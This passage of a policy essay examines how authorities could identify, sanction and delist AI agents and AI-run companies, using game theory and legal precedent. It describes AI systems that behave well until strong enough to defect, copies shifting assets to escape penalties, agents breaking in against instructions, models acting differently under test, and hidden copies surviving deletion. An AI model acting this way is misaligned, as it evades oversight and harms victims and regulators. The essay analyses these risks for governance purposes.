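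Selection is slow when someone keeps covering a company's losses. An owner who does this for her agent, or a gang that treats the losses as a business expense, can keep a badly organised company alive for years. Selection also rewards unlawful profit as much as lawful profit, so where enforcement is poor, the surviving companies may be coherent but criminal. Suppose companies each hold 100 units and can gain 60 by breaking the law, and the authority seizes everything from those it catches. If it catches one in ten, nine end up with 160 units and one with nothing, an average of 144, while companies that obeyed the law still have 100. Breaking the law is more profitable on average unless the authority catches at least 37.5% of offenders.

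The argument applies even less to groups that span several companies. Ten managers that are copies of one model and share its goals could run ten A-corps. One A-corp could move its money to the other nine before breaking the law, as the devoted twin did. Courts can sometimes reverse such a transfer, but only after somebody has noticed that the ten belong together, which is the identification problem the A-corp was supposed to remove.

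The claim remains untested. An inexpensive experiment would give models with conflicting tasks a shared budget and the ability to issue tokens, then check whether they restrict each other as the theory predicts. Until someone runs it, an authority would do better to treat the A-corp as an entity with an identifying number and a bank account, without assuming anything about the goals of the AIs inside it.

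### AIs that wait, and AIs that grow rich

Arbel and colleagues defend letting AIs own property, even though some may behave well only until they are strong enough to misbehave. They argue that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that a registered company lets authorities monitor what it accumulates and confiscate it. A lawful way to prosper also makes rebellion less tempting, and other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have reason to help stop a rogue AI.

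The point about visibility is sound, because an authority that can see a company's holdings can cap them or ask questions while the company is still small. The point about temptation holds only if the prize is small enough. A company that has honestly built up $1 million might get the chance to take $10 million. Even with an 80% chance of losing everything, it would expect to end with a fifth of $11 million, or $2.2 million. Unless its future honest earnings are worth more than the $1.2 million difference, the authority can infer little from years of good behaviour about what the company will do next.

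Help from other A-corps is uncertain too. If most of them run on the same two or three models, whatever leads one to break the law may lead many others to break it at the same time. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could require more variety in how developers train models, which would reduce this risk.

A-corps might also accumulate so much of the economy that people lose their influence over it. Without A-corps, though, the profits from automation would quite possibly go to the few companies that develop AI, and governments can tax A-corps, license them and keep them out of sensitive industries. These points answer the complaint that A-corps would be worse than the alternative, but governments might be unwilling to use those powers against companies that supplied a large share of their tax revenue. Sanctions would also become harder, because freezing a company that thousands of suppliers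 depend on hurts the suppliers first.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may be the first country to legislate for companies run by AI. Its government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026, and President Javier Milei promoted the idea of a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times* in June. The bill defines an automated company as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. Such a company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

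CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that an AI-run company would still need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. The company would be liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the government's allies revived the committee debate in August despite criticism of the plan, and Ámbito describes the bill as still in committee.

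*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, supports the bill's direction but criticizes its details, calling the naming rule "A label, not a leash". The bill makes a company pay for what its agents do, but it provides no register of keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim may never learn which company's agents did the harm. The rival in the freight example would have this problem, because the instance that copied its prices didn't leave a company name. The human administrator is more useful to an authority than the label, because an official can write to him, provided he isn't another paid signatory.

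The bill is stricter with a second type of company, in which members vote with digital tokens. It would require the people who use the tokens to be identified and registered. A government spokesperson told CNA that organisations preferring full anonymity could continue outside the scheme without its legal benefits. An authority would presumably most want those organisations to join.

Argentina also shows why lenient jurisdictions are a problem for this approach. The ministry behind the bill takes Ireland as its model and wants Argentina to be the "beachhead" for investment in automated companies, according to La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*. The minister, Federico Sturzenegger, has imagined 50 million AI agents producing for the world and paying their taxes in Argentina. A country with that ambition has little reason to ask probing questions at registration, and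 even if it did, another country could ask fewer.

Arbel and colleagues answer that countries could recognise each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards, and that a large market acting alone would push the others to follow. This should work for an agent that needs customers or a bank account in that market, because a country can tell its banks to turn away any AI-run company whose register doesn't name the owners. But some large market has to go first, and an agent that sells data online for cryptocurrency may never need that market's banks.

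### Why free new names defeat a sanction

If the authority freezes one A-corp, whoever is behind the freight agent can register another. Arbel and colleagues respond in a footnote that each new company costs money to register and capitalise, and that splitting a business into many companies makes it awkward to run. They give the example of AT&T, which has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. They also promise to address the problem of criminals who evade the law by switching identity, but their chapter on objections doesn't do so.

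AT&T is a poor comparison because its name is worth keeping. A company facing a freeze wants to shed its name, and to do that it needs only one new shell company at a time rather than millions.

Computer scientists studied how to stop one party from posing as many long before AI agents existed. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked whether a network with no central authority could do this. If the network makes each newcomer solve a puzzle that keeps a computer busy, someone with a hundred times the necessary computing power can solve a hundred puzzles and join as a hundred members. If the puzzles don't all have to be solved at the same time, one machine can solve them in turn and join as any number of members. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions,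 only a central authority that issues identities can prevent the attack.

A computing test would be especially useless for AI agents, because computing power is the resource a large swarm has most of. The attack also pays well. Chan and colleagues mention a man who generated music with software, created many fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick model how free name changes affect reputation. Many players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players can look up what a name has done before, but anyone can return under a new one. If everyone treats newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and be treated well again, because other players can't tell him from an honest newcomer who also has a blank record.

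Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly for a while. A cheat who returns under a new name then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Letting people change their names therefore harms honest newcomers. The dues also have to be large enough to deter cheating. If a cheat gains 60 units and has an 80% chance of losing his name, his dues must come to more than 75 units. If newcomers earn 10 units a month less than established players, that takes more than seven months.

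They considered two ways to spare newcomers. One is to give every person one free, permanent name, using encryption to hide whose it is. A cheat then couldn't start again under a new name. This could work for the human owners of agents, but not for the agents themselves, because they can be copied. But people would sell their names. The signatory in the earlier example charged $500 a month, a small expense for anyone stealing tens of thousands of dollars.

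The other way is to charge an entry fee, which a registry of A-corps could hold as a deposit and return to companies that close with a clean record.

### How large a deposit has to be

Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance that the authority detects it and ties it to the right company, and *D* the deposit. A company that breaks the law gains *g* for certain and loses *D* with probability *p*. Its expected profit is *g* − *pD*, which is negative only if *D* is greater than *g*/*p*. If *g* is 60 units and *p* is 80%, the deposit must exceed 60/0.8, or 75 units.

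If the authority can also take back the gain when it catches the company, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pD*, and the deposit need only exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 15 units. The deposit must be larger for fast agents, because they may commit several violations before anyone reacts but can lose the deposit only once. The table shows the amount the deposit must exceed, rounded to whole units, when the gain is 60 units per violation.

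| Chance of detecting each violation | One violation | One violation, gain taken back | Five violations before anyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 300 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 310 |
| 10% | 600 | 540 | 733 |

A deposit has an advantage over the penalties for the ten copies in the earlier example, because nobody can move money that the registry already holds. A manager that cares only about its own company loses that company's deposit, and a group of devoted copies loses one of its deposits. The other nine companies lose nothing. Both kinds of manager expect to lose more than they gain, so the authority doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with.

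The same holds for new shell companies, as long as each must pay its own deposit. A hidden party that uses five companies must then pay five deposits.

This assumes that the manager takes the deposit into account. If a human owner paid it without telling the agent, only the owner has a reason to be careful. A deposit well below *g*/*p* could do harm, because a model might treat it as the price of a violation. Some models seem to have treated the small fine in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment this way.

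### Whom deposits exclude, and what insurance would change

If a unit is $1,000, the deposit of 75 units is $75,000. The passive owner in the earlier example makes about $6,000 a month from her freight business, so she would have to deposit more than a year's profit before her agent booked its first load. If she could borrow the money at 10%, it would cost her $7,500 a year. A large haulage company could easily afford this. Friedman and Resnick foresaw that entry fees would let everyone trust newcomers but keep out honest people who expect to earn little. The deposit would exclude a student with an idea and no savings, but a well-funded fraud ring would still pay it if it expected to steal enough.

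A registry could reduce the damage by basing each agent's deposit on what that agent could gain. An agent that only compares timetables might need no deposit. Tokens help limit the possible gain from purchases, since a company whose agents can spend no more than $1,000 in total can't misuse more than that by buying things. But tokens don't limit what an agent could gain from a break-in.

Compulsory insurance would be far cheaper than a deposit for honest owners. If one insured agent in 500 causes $75,000 of damage in a year, the average cost is $150 per agent, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The freight broker and most students could easily afford that. Insurance would also compensate the rival, whereas a deposit does so only if the law directs the money to the rival.

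But insurance spreads the loss, and deterrence requires that whoever could have prevented the loss bear it. With a $5,000 deductible and an 80% detection rate, an owner whose agent takes $60,000 worth of data expects to lose only $4,000. To deter her as well as the deposit does, the deductible would have to be $75,000, which she may not have. Insurers usually exclude deliberate crimes by the customer, but an owner can say, often truthfully, that she never asked for the break-in.

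Insurers could make up some of the difference by being selective about whom they cover. They can ask which model an agent uses, insist on spending limits and inspect the token records, and they risk their own money if they check badly. They would also charge a new company more than one with a clean record, so the newcomer would pay dues much as Friedman and Resnick described. But the dues would probably be too small. If a good record saved a company $1,000 a month in premiums, a company that abandoned its name would take more than six years to lose $75,000.

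A government could therefore use both insurance, to pay victims, and a deposit, to deter misconduct. The deposit could be closer to $15,000 than $75,000 for agents whose gains the authority can usually recover. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's identity record could include an insurer that takes on some responsibility for what the agent does. If suppliers had to check that an agent had valid cover before serving it, the insurer could stop the agent from using those suppliers by cancelling its policy.

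## Wrong targets, appeals and removal from the list

An authority that relies on log searches, warning signs and guesses about hidden owners will sometimes freeze the wrong account. An honest customer then loses money and computing time. Such mistakes can also make sanctions less of a deterrent, because people have less reason to obey a rule if those who obey it can lose their assets too.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

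Let *g* be the gain from a violation and *s* the loss from a sanction. The authority sanctions a violator with probability *p*₁ and someone who complied with probability *p*₀. A violator can expect *g* − *p*₁*s*, and a complier can expect −*p*₀*s*. The sanction therefore deters only if (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*s* is greater than *g*.

Suppose an agent gains 60 units by violating a rule and loses 100 if sanctioned, and the authority sanctions 80% of violators. If the authority also sanctions 5% of compliers, a violator's expected loss from sanctions is 75 units more than a complier's. This exceeds the gain of 60, so the sanction deters. If the authority sanctions 30% of compliers, the difference falls to 50 and the agent does better by violating. The two choices are equal when the authority sanctions 20% of compliers.

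In 1986 the economist Ivan Png modelled both kinds of error, sanctioning someone who complied and letting a violator go. In his model, sanctioning one more in every hundred compliers weakens deterrence by the same amount as letting one more in every hundred violators go. *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989) studies legal error together with litigation.

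Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how such errors affect theft among students in Milan. Each student had €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger. A thief who was caught paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen money. When the system made no errors, 29.2% of students stole. That rose to 81.3% when half the thieves escaped, and to 86.5% when the system instead fined half the students who hadn't stolen. The increases were probably so large because the fine equalled the gain, so any error made theft profitable.

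In a second experiment, wrongful fines again led to more theft than wrongful escapes (91.7% against 75%), but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted the students' starting money. Whichever error they faced, students stole more when the choice was between nothing and €10 than when it was between €10 and €20. They seem to have cared about ending up with nothing, and injustice itself made no measurable difference.

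### Mistaken identity

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argued that Png's result holds only when a court misjudges what somebody did. If a man decides not to rob a bank, no court can wrongly convict him of that robbery, because it never happened. A court might still convict him of somebody else's robbery, but that risk lowers his payoff equally whether or not he robs the bank, so it does not affect his decision.

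Many mistakes about AI agents would be about which agent acted. For example, a vendor's log search might flag an innocent account when another account broke into a booking system. Other mistakes would be about what the agent did, such as treating an agent that read a rival's public price list as if it had broken in. A cautious operator who feared this kind of mistake might keep its agent away from rivals' websites altogether.

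Lando's argument is weaker when a sanction takes everything, because an authority can empty an account only once. Let *q* be the chance of a freeze for somebody else's act, and suppose a violator has an 80% chance of a freeze for their own. A complier loses everything with probability *q*, and a violator with probability 0.8 + 0.2*q*. Violating therefore raises the chance of losing everything by 0.8(1 − *q*), so a loss of 100 deters a gain of 60 only if *q* is below 25%.

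Lando similarly argues that a second sanction may hurt less than the first, but considers the effect small because so few innocent people are convicted. With five murders per 100,000 people, each person's risk of conviction would be five in 100,000 even if courts convicted at random. An AI agent's risk could be much higher if investigators keep returning to the same few hundred accounts whose traffic happens to match their searches.

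A wrong conviction may also end the search for the real culprit. Lando estimates that this would lower the expected sanction by only about three percentage points, even if 10% of offences led to a wrongful conviction and 30% of those cases could otherwise have been solved. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) defends the older view. Lando makes an exception for offenders who frame somebody else, which could easily become common with AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through other people's accounts, and by the time an authority clears those people, the vendor's logs may be gone.

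The formula also assumes that the target knows about the sanction and wants to avoid the loss, which may be true of a freight broker but not of its agent. Punishing the wrong copy may still deter if the copies share goals, as the devoted twins do.

Compensation can restore some of the lost deterrence, as Rizzolli and Stanca note, citing earlier work on state liability for wrongful convictions. In the example where the authority sanctions 30% of compliers, paying each sanctioned complier a little over 33 units makes complying worthwhile again. An appeals process that returns everything to more than a third of them has the same effect, provided violators don't win their appeals too.

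Even if Lando is right that most mistakes hardly affect deterrence, innocent people still lose their accounts, and that harm is reason enough to demand strong evidence. *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) disputes the idea that deterrence explains why criminal courts demand such strong evidence.

### Kadi's twelve years in court

In October 2001 the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi sued, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had not disclosed the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The court left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct the fault.

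The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons, read his reply and kept him on the list. A lower EU court annulled this second listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013. It held that when a listed person disputes the reasons, the authorities must substantiate at least one that is enough to support the listing. The Security Council had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

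Kadi had the money and lawyers for a lawsuit that lasted almost twelve years. The people behind a small AI business probably would not have them, and the model they used when the case began would be long out of date by the time it ended.

### The Ombudsperson's caseload

The United Nations Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list, which now also covers Islamic State. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the office had accepted 111 petitions by then, of which 102 had been decided. The Council's sanctions committee granted 71, removing 66 people and 28 organisations from the list, and refused 31.

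People with good cases are more likely to apply for removal, and a person can deserve removal because he has changed since a correct listing. A success rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of listings were mistakes. The number of petitions is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Malanjum received no new petitions in the six months before his letter, and he thinks one possible reason for the low numbers is that listed people don't know the office exists.

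His description of the Ombudsperson's work shows that a serious review involves asking governments for their evidence, travelling to the petitioner's country and interviewing the petitioner or his lawyer. The office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, but seven governments did not respond in the two cases that closed during the period. Lawyers helped in 64 of the 111 cases.

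The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The office covers only this list, so a person on another UN list cannot use it, and neither can a company sanctioned only by a national government.

### Shared names and cautious banks

Many people whom sanctions harm by mistake never appear on a list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez, a California man, because a credit report marked him as a possible match for somebody on OFAC's sanctions list. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. His lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses recover damages for the false alerts.

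A birth date would clear most people wrongly matched to a sanctions list within seconds, but AI agents have no equivalent. Two innocent freight agents may run the same model as a listed agent, with similar instructions and on neighbouring servers, and a supplier that screens for "an agent like the listed one" would stop both. Entries for AI agents therefore need account numbers, keys or other exact identifiers, and suppliers should ignore similarities in writing style or choice of model.

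Banks sometimes refuse a whole class of customers to avoid checking each one. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms because it feared that criminals or terrorists might use the firms. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court order that kept its account open for a time, and the two companies settled in 2014.

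Such a bank may be acting rationally, because it is penalized for missing a front but not for turning away an honest customer. Suppose it earns $300 a year from a small customer and sees a one in 10,000 chance that the customer is a front it will fail to notice, which would bring a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the bank closes the account, although 9,999 of 10,000 such customers are honest. A $500 manual check would not save the account either, because it costs more than the account earns in a year.

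Model vendors and cloud companies would face the same incentives after the first large penalty for serving a listed agent. A vendor could bar small freight brokers from running agents instead of reading thousands of logs. An authority could reduce this over-compliance by promising not to penalise suppliers that made and recorded a reasonable check. It could also require suppliers to give a reason when they close an account, so that the customer can contest it.

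### Penalising a whole model family

If an authority can't tell which copy of a model caused the harm, it could penalise the whole model family, for example by closing every account that uses the model. As in the earlier example of ten copies, this can deter copies that share the same goals.

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson made a broader case for group penalties that does not depend on shared goals. Members of a group can often identify a wrongdoer when outsiders can't, so penalizing all of them gives them a reason to watch and control one another. With AI, the developer is best placed to watch and control the agents, since it can retrain the model, monitor its use and warn operators.

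Evidence is mixed on whether group liability makes people police one another. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan studied a Philippine bank whose borrowers had to cover each other's unpaid loans. The bank removed this duty from a randomly chosen half of its lending groups, and repayment did not get worse over the following three years. The groups had formed under the old rule and still met regularly, so some of the pressure to repay may have survived.

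Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied a much harsher penalty, the Israeli army's demolition of Palestinian houses during the second intifada. Suicide attacks fell immediately after the army demolished the homes of attackers and their associates, but rose after it demolished houses because of their location rather than anyone's conduct. A dead attacker, like an AI instance that has ended, cannot be punished, so demolition could deter attacks only through its effect on people the attacker cared about. The Geneva Conventions forbid collective penalties on civilians under occupation, whether or not they deter attacks.

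As a group grows, group penalties stop deterring copies that care only about themselves. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of committing a violation this year, the authority detects 80% of violations, and a single detected violation makes every copy lose its 100 units. The table shows what one copy faces if it complies and if it violates.

| Copies in the group | Chance of losing everything if it complies | Chance if it violates | Extra expected loss from violating |
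|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 80 units |
| 2 | 4% | 81% | 77 units |
| 10 | 31% | 86% | 55 units |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 100% | about 1 unit |

When the gain from misbehaving is 60 units, the penalty deters copies in groups of up to eight. In a group of 100, a well-behaved copy will almost certainly lose everything because of what the others do, so it has almost no reason to stay well behaved.

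A developer can change this if it controls the copies. If it cuts each copy's chance of a violation from 5% to 0.01%, the extra loss from violating in a group of 100 rises back to about 79 units. A vendor that keeps the weights on its own servers might do this with a new release. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make the fraud ring install it.

Even where the developer has control, the authority can fine it for each violation it could have prevented, which gives it much the same incentive as shutting down the whole family of copies. A hospital that uses one copy to summarise patients' notes can then keep it running. Shutting down the whole family makes sense only in an emergency, such as when every copy shares a dangerous flaw that nobody can repair in time.

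### Who answers for a listed agent

A fair procedure needs somebody to argue the target's side. The operator could do this, but its interests may conflict with the agent's. An operator who ordered a break-in would have reason to blame the agent, and one who had found a cheaper agent might not bother to appeal. The vendor could also argue for the agent, but it has its own reputation to protect. A registered company of the kind Arbel and colleagues describe could litigate in its own name, but the agents that most need identifying are unlikely to belong to one.

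An authority could appoint an independent advocate whenever the operator is missing or has a conflict of interest. The advocate would not need to show that the agent has rights, because the question is whether the authority has the correct target, and a mistake would harm customers and creditors.

The advocate could also use evidence from rerunning the agent, which has no equivalent in human cases. If the vendor saved the agent's weights, instructions and memory from before the break-in, investigators could run it again in a copy of the same situation. One repetition would prove little, because models can respond differently to the same input and may behave differently when they detect a test. But if the agent stayed out of the booking system in 200 repetitions, the authority should look more closely at whether somebody else used the account.

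Both sides need to know how the authority found its target. Under the approach in *Kadi*, a bare statement that "technical analysis" pointed to an account would not withstand a legal challenge. The authority should disclose the search method, the number of accounts it searched and the rate of false matches, since a match means little without them. Some details, such as the signals it plants in web pages, would help other agents evade the next search. The authority could show these details only to an advocate with security clearance and give the operator a summary.

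### How long a freeze can last before a decision

A provisional freeze has to come before the hearing, or the agent will move its money. In February 2006 OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether to list the charity. The freeze had no end date. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by acting without a warrant and by failing to give KindHearts a proper chance to respond. By then the charity had been unable to use its money for three and a half years.

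Since 2022, British law has let ministers list a person quickly in some urgent cases if certain allied governments have already done so. The listing lapses after 56 days unless ministers extend it for another 56, and after that they must show that the person meets the ordinary test.

Even 56 days is a long time for a business that runs on one AI agent. A hold on computing time could expire after three days, which should be long enough for the authority to read the logs, unless it shows an independent reviewer what it has found in them. A freeze on money could last the full 56 days, because tracing owners takes longer than reading logs and the money will still be there afterwards.

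### Licences for people who depend on the target

A licence permits something that a sanction otherwise forbids. Sabatini and Isard report that sanctions can make it harder for charities to deliver aid in war zones. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Listing an AI agent or its operator would require licences for wages, customers' refunds and legal fees, so that the freeze does not harm the broker's staff or prevent an appeal.

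Customers who depend on the agent itself also need time to replace it. The authority could let a hospital keep running an unmodified copy on its own servers for 90 days, provided the copy has no internet access. It should publish such licences together with the listing. If the hospital has to apply for a licence and wait, its doctors lose the system in the meantime, and a cautious cloud company may close its account before the licence arrives.

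### When the target has changed

A human who wants to leave a sanctions list can show that he has cut his ties with an armed group. An AI agent may change far more thoroughly, because its operator may retrain, replace or delete the model. The authority then has to decide whether the reason for the listing still applies.

Whether retraining or replacing an agent's model justifies taking the agent off the list depends on what caused the harm. If a broker told its agent to get a rival's prices by any means, retraining the model would change little while that instruction remained. If the model broke into the rival's systems against its instructions, replacing it might remove the problem, as long as the new model doesn't inherit notes describing how to get in. If the owner was the danger, the listing should stay with the owner, whatever software he uses.

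Tests can support a claim that retraining worked, but they need to be extensive. If an agent still broke in on 1% of occasions, it would pass all 300 of 300 independent tests about 5% of the time. Passing all 300 is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, an agent that meets the same opportunity 1,000 times a week could still break in nearly ten times. The tests should also include situations that the operator did not know about when it retrained the model.

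An operator can easily claim to have deleted a listed agent, but the claim is hard to prove. Even OpenAI at first missed a running version of its own research models after the Hugging Face attack. An operator who wants to keep a listed agent needs only a hidden copy of its notes and a model from any vendor. After a deletion, the authority could take the entry off the active list but keep the identifiers, so that it can act quickly if they reappear.

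An authority could recognise a successor agent by the same links it uses to recognise a successor company, such as shared keys and records. But a buyer of the broker's used server would share some of these links, so the authority should impose a short provisional freeze on the alleged successor and give it a hearing, rather than simply extend the old list entry to it.

Sabatini and Isard recommend that governments plan the steps for lifting a sanction when they design it. For an AI agent, the operator could get computing time back in stages, perhaps a tenth of its previous allowance for a month while the vendor reads the logs, then the rest if nothing goes wrong. A fixed expiry date would also help. An agent's model and instructions may change completely within a year, and the authority would have to justify the listing again. If it keeps the listing, it should update the published reasons.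 Malanjum asks for the same on the UN list, because petitioners who apply again otherwise have to answer an outdated case.

### Signs that a listing has missed

The authority has probably sanctioned the wrong party when the harmful conduct continues without a pause. If victims reported twelve similar break-ins a month before the listing and still report twelve a month after it, the culprit lost nothing it needed. North Korean hackers likewise kept access to Tornado Cash's pools after OFAC listed the pools.

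Break-ins that stop and then resume suggest that the authority found the right agent but did not take enough from it. At twelve break-ins a month, a week with none would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and two weeks with none less than 1% of the time. If the break-ins resume from new accounts with the same payment card or notes, the agent has replaced what it lost. New accounts without such a link may belong to an imitator, and the authority would need to investigate them separately before extending the listing to them.

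The authority should also check who is losing money. If licence requests come only from employees and customers, and the frozen accounts contain ordinary business records with no trace of the rival's prices, the listing is probably hurting only bystanders. Sabatini and Isard want governments to measure the unintended effects of sanctions as well as their success, and an authority could start by publishing both measures 30 days after each listing. If the evidence points to a mistake, it should release the accounts at once, pay for the losses and ask the vendors what logs they still have.
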